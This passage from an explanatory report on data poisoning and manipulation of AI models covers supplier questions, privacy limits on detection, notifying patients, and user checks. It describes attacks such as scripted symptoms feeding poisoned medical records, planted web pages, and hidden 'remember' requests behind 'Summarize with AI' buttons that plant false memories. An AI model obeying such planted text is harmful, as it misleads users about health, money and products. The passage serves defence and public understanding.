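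The China Media Project accepts that shoppers face a real danger, but thinks this danger helps to justify restrictions that go too far. Officials can enforce a rule that sellers must label paid promotion without deciding which political opinions are true, but a rule against "value infiltration" requires them to make that decision and could also remove accurate reporting that the government dislikes.

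### What to ask a supplier

A hospital, bank or public body can ask a supplier for evidence without waiting for the law. It has the most influence before it signs the contract, and the supplier would need the same evidence anyway to comply with Articles 10 and 15.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the training data come from, and who could change it? | A dated list of sources and of everyone with write access | "Publicly available data" |
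| Who labelled the data, and who checked the labels? | Records of each labeller's work, the share rechecked and the errors found | "Medical experts" |
| How did you test for poisoning? | A report that names the attacks tried, the model version and the success rates | A high benchmark score |
| How often does the system fail each group we serve? | Error rates and case numbers by group, for this version and the last | One overall accuracy figure |
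| Who can change the system after we buy it? | A log of changes, and a contract that requires notice of new ones | "Continuous improvement" |
| Can you rerun an old decision on an earlier version? | A demonstration with a real case from last year | "We keep backups" |
| What happens if we suspect poisoning? | A named contact, time limits and a right to see the evidence | "We comply with all applicable laws" |

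A hospital should press hardest for answers about missed diagnoses in each group, and a bank should press hardest for answers about rerunning old decisions. A public body should also ask for a sample explanation that an ordinary applicant could understand. Matheson recommends establishing who can change each safety-critical part of a product, who reviews its performance and who decides when to act, then securing access to that information by contract.

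Checklists can fail to show whether a supplier tested for data poisoning. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* suggests yes-or-no checks, such as whether the supplier has completed and recorded tests under difficult conditions. A supplier could truthfully answer yes after testing blurred scans but no poisoned ones, so the buyer should read the test report. A small clinic may not get this report from a large supplier, but several clinics buying together might.

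### Privacy and the search for poisoned data

The comparisons that reveal poisoning often need information about many people, and privacy law restricts its use for good reason. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which people visit doctors and recite scripted symptoms. Software that writes up the visits puts the false histories into medical records, and other models later train on those records. Each record looks legitimate, and staff would notice the scripts only by comparing many patients' files. The researchers estimate that the attack would cost $50,000 to $200,000, but they know of no precedent and have low confidence in the scenario.

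Hospitals can do some of the comparison by sharing counts instead of files. Suppose a clean model would miss two cancers a year in one group at each hospital, and this year it missed four at one of them. Four or more would happen by chance about 14% of the time, so that hospital would learn little from its own count. If ten hospitals using the same model each missed four, the total would be 40 instead of the expected 20, and a total that high would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Even a count can identify someone with a rare disease in a small town, so a health authority should collect the counts and publish only the totals.

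Comparing groups may also require sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity. The EU's 2026 amendments let the developers and users of any AI system process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that this permission doesn't require them to look for bias. The permission would help a hospital find a model that had become worse for one ethnic group, whatever the cause, but it isn't a general licence to search patients' records for signs of an attacker.

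### Telling people after an incident

Suppose the hypothetical scan model, which misses 24 cases of disease a year in one group of patients, runs for a year before anyone notices the problem. The hospital can't tell which 24 patients the model missed, so it has to recheck all 3,984 scans from that group that the model called healthy, or 166 for each missed case. At five minutes a scan, this would take one radiologist about eight weeks.

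If the hospital waits until the end to tell anyone, a patient with symptoms may spend those weeks trusting a false result. If it tells everyone at once, it will frighten nearly 4,000 people, most of whom are healthy. It should still tell them promptly, because some can act on the news, and it can reduce the fear by being specific:

"Between March 4 last year and March 3 this year, software that helps us read scans may have missed signs of disease. A radiologist is checking your scan again, and we will write to you by May 8. If you have any of the symptoms listed below, please call this number today and don't wait for our letter."

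The message doesn't mention an attack. If the hospital has evidence of one, it should tell patients, but they need the recheck whatever the cause. A bank in the same position should offer each refused applicant a new decision, repay any excess interest it charged borrowers and correct what it told credit agencies.

If someone alters people's actual records, the GDPR may treat this as a personal data breach. The institution would then normally have to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours, and also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Adding invented patients to a training set probably wouldn't count as a breach, although it could do just as much harm.

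### A routine for users

Nobody can check every answer, so the effort should depend on what a wrong one could cost.

| What a wrong answer could cost | What to do before acting on it |
|---|---|
| A few minutes or a bad lunch | Nothing more |
| An expensive purchase or a badly informed vote | Open the cited pages, find out who runs them and look for one independent source |
| Health, savings, a home or legal rights | Do the same if there is time, then ask a doctor, pharmacist, lawyer or qualified financial adviser |

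In a medical emergency, the user should call for help first.

Users can check whether a cited page contains the claim, since AI summaries sometimes cite pages that don't. They can then look for a named owner and a real address, and search for the owner's name elsewhere. A professional design is weak evidence that a site is legitimate, as the fake local newspapers showed.

Sources are independent if they got their information separately, so a Reddit comment and an article based on it count as one source. To check a clinic, a user could look up its doctors in the official medical register.

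Saved memories need a separate check, because the false note may not appear in any answer. Microsoft advises users to look through their assistant's saved memories, which most assistants show in their settings, and delete any they don't recognise. A good time to do this is after clicking a "Summarize with AI" button. Hovering over the button before clicking may show the hidden request, and the word "remember" in it is a warning sign. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation. The explanation may contain a useful clue, but the assistant still has the same memories when it gives it, so a convincing explanation isn't evidence that the recommendation is sound.

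### When two chatbots agree

A second chatbot may not provide an independent opinion, because both chatbots may draw on the same planted page, training text or base model. Several chatbots recommended the Apollo-9, for example.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a search returns a planted page, and a chatbot that reads it repeats the false claim 80% of the time. One chatbot would repeat the claim 8% of the time. If two chatbots searched independently, both would repeat it in 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.64%, of cases. If they used the same search results, both would repeat it in 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.80, or 6.4%, of cases, ten times as often. Disagreement between chatbots is more useful to the user than agreement, because it means at least one of them is wrong.

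### Do people check, and do warnings help?

Many people don't open the sources that AI answers cite. The Pew Research Center studied the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. Some answers, such as the date of a bank holiday, don't need checking. The figures don't measure how often people check answers about their health, but they suggest that a link under an answer protects few users by itself.

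A warning of uncertainty within an AI's answer can help users avoid mistakes. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with words like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. However, a poisoned model may state wrong answers confidently, so it might not give this warning when users need it.

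General warnings have a downside. Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested common ways of fighting misinformation on more than 6,000 people in the US, Poland and Hong Kong. The methods made people less likely to believe false claims, but also more sceptical of true ones. The study didn't involve chatbots, but general warnings about them could easily have the same effect.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are poisoned, and a warning makes users reject half of the poisoned answers and a tenth of the sound ones. Users avoid 10 bad answers and lose 98 good ones. The warning is worthwhile only if a bad answer does at least about ten times as much harm as losing a good one. This could easily be true of drug doses but not of restaurant recommendations, so warnings make more sense on high-stakes or thinly sourced answers than on every answer.

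### What users cannot detect

A user can't check a source that the answer doesn't show. The researcher Nick Cleveland-Stout, quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review, warns that once planted text becomes training data, "you won't be able to fact-check it." The user may still be able to check the claim elsewhere, though.

Other kinds of harm give the user no claim to check. If a model wrongly labels a scan healthy, the patient can't see the tumour it missed, and if a chatbot leaves out a good product, the customer doesn't know which one.

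An institution can find errors caused by poisoned data because it has many people's results and can keep older versions of its model. A bank, for example, can compare refusal rates across its customers and run a refused application through last year's model. The borrower can't do either, so telling users to "check important information" doesn't replace the bank's own checks.
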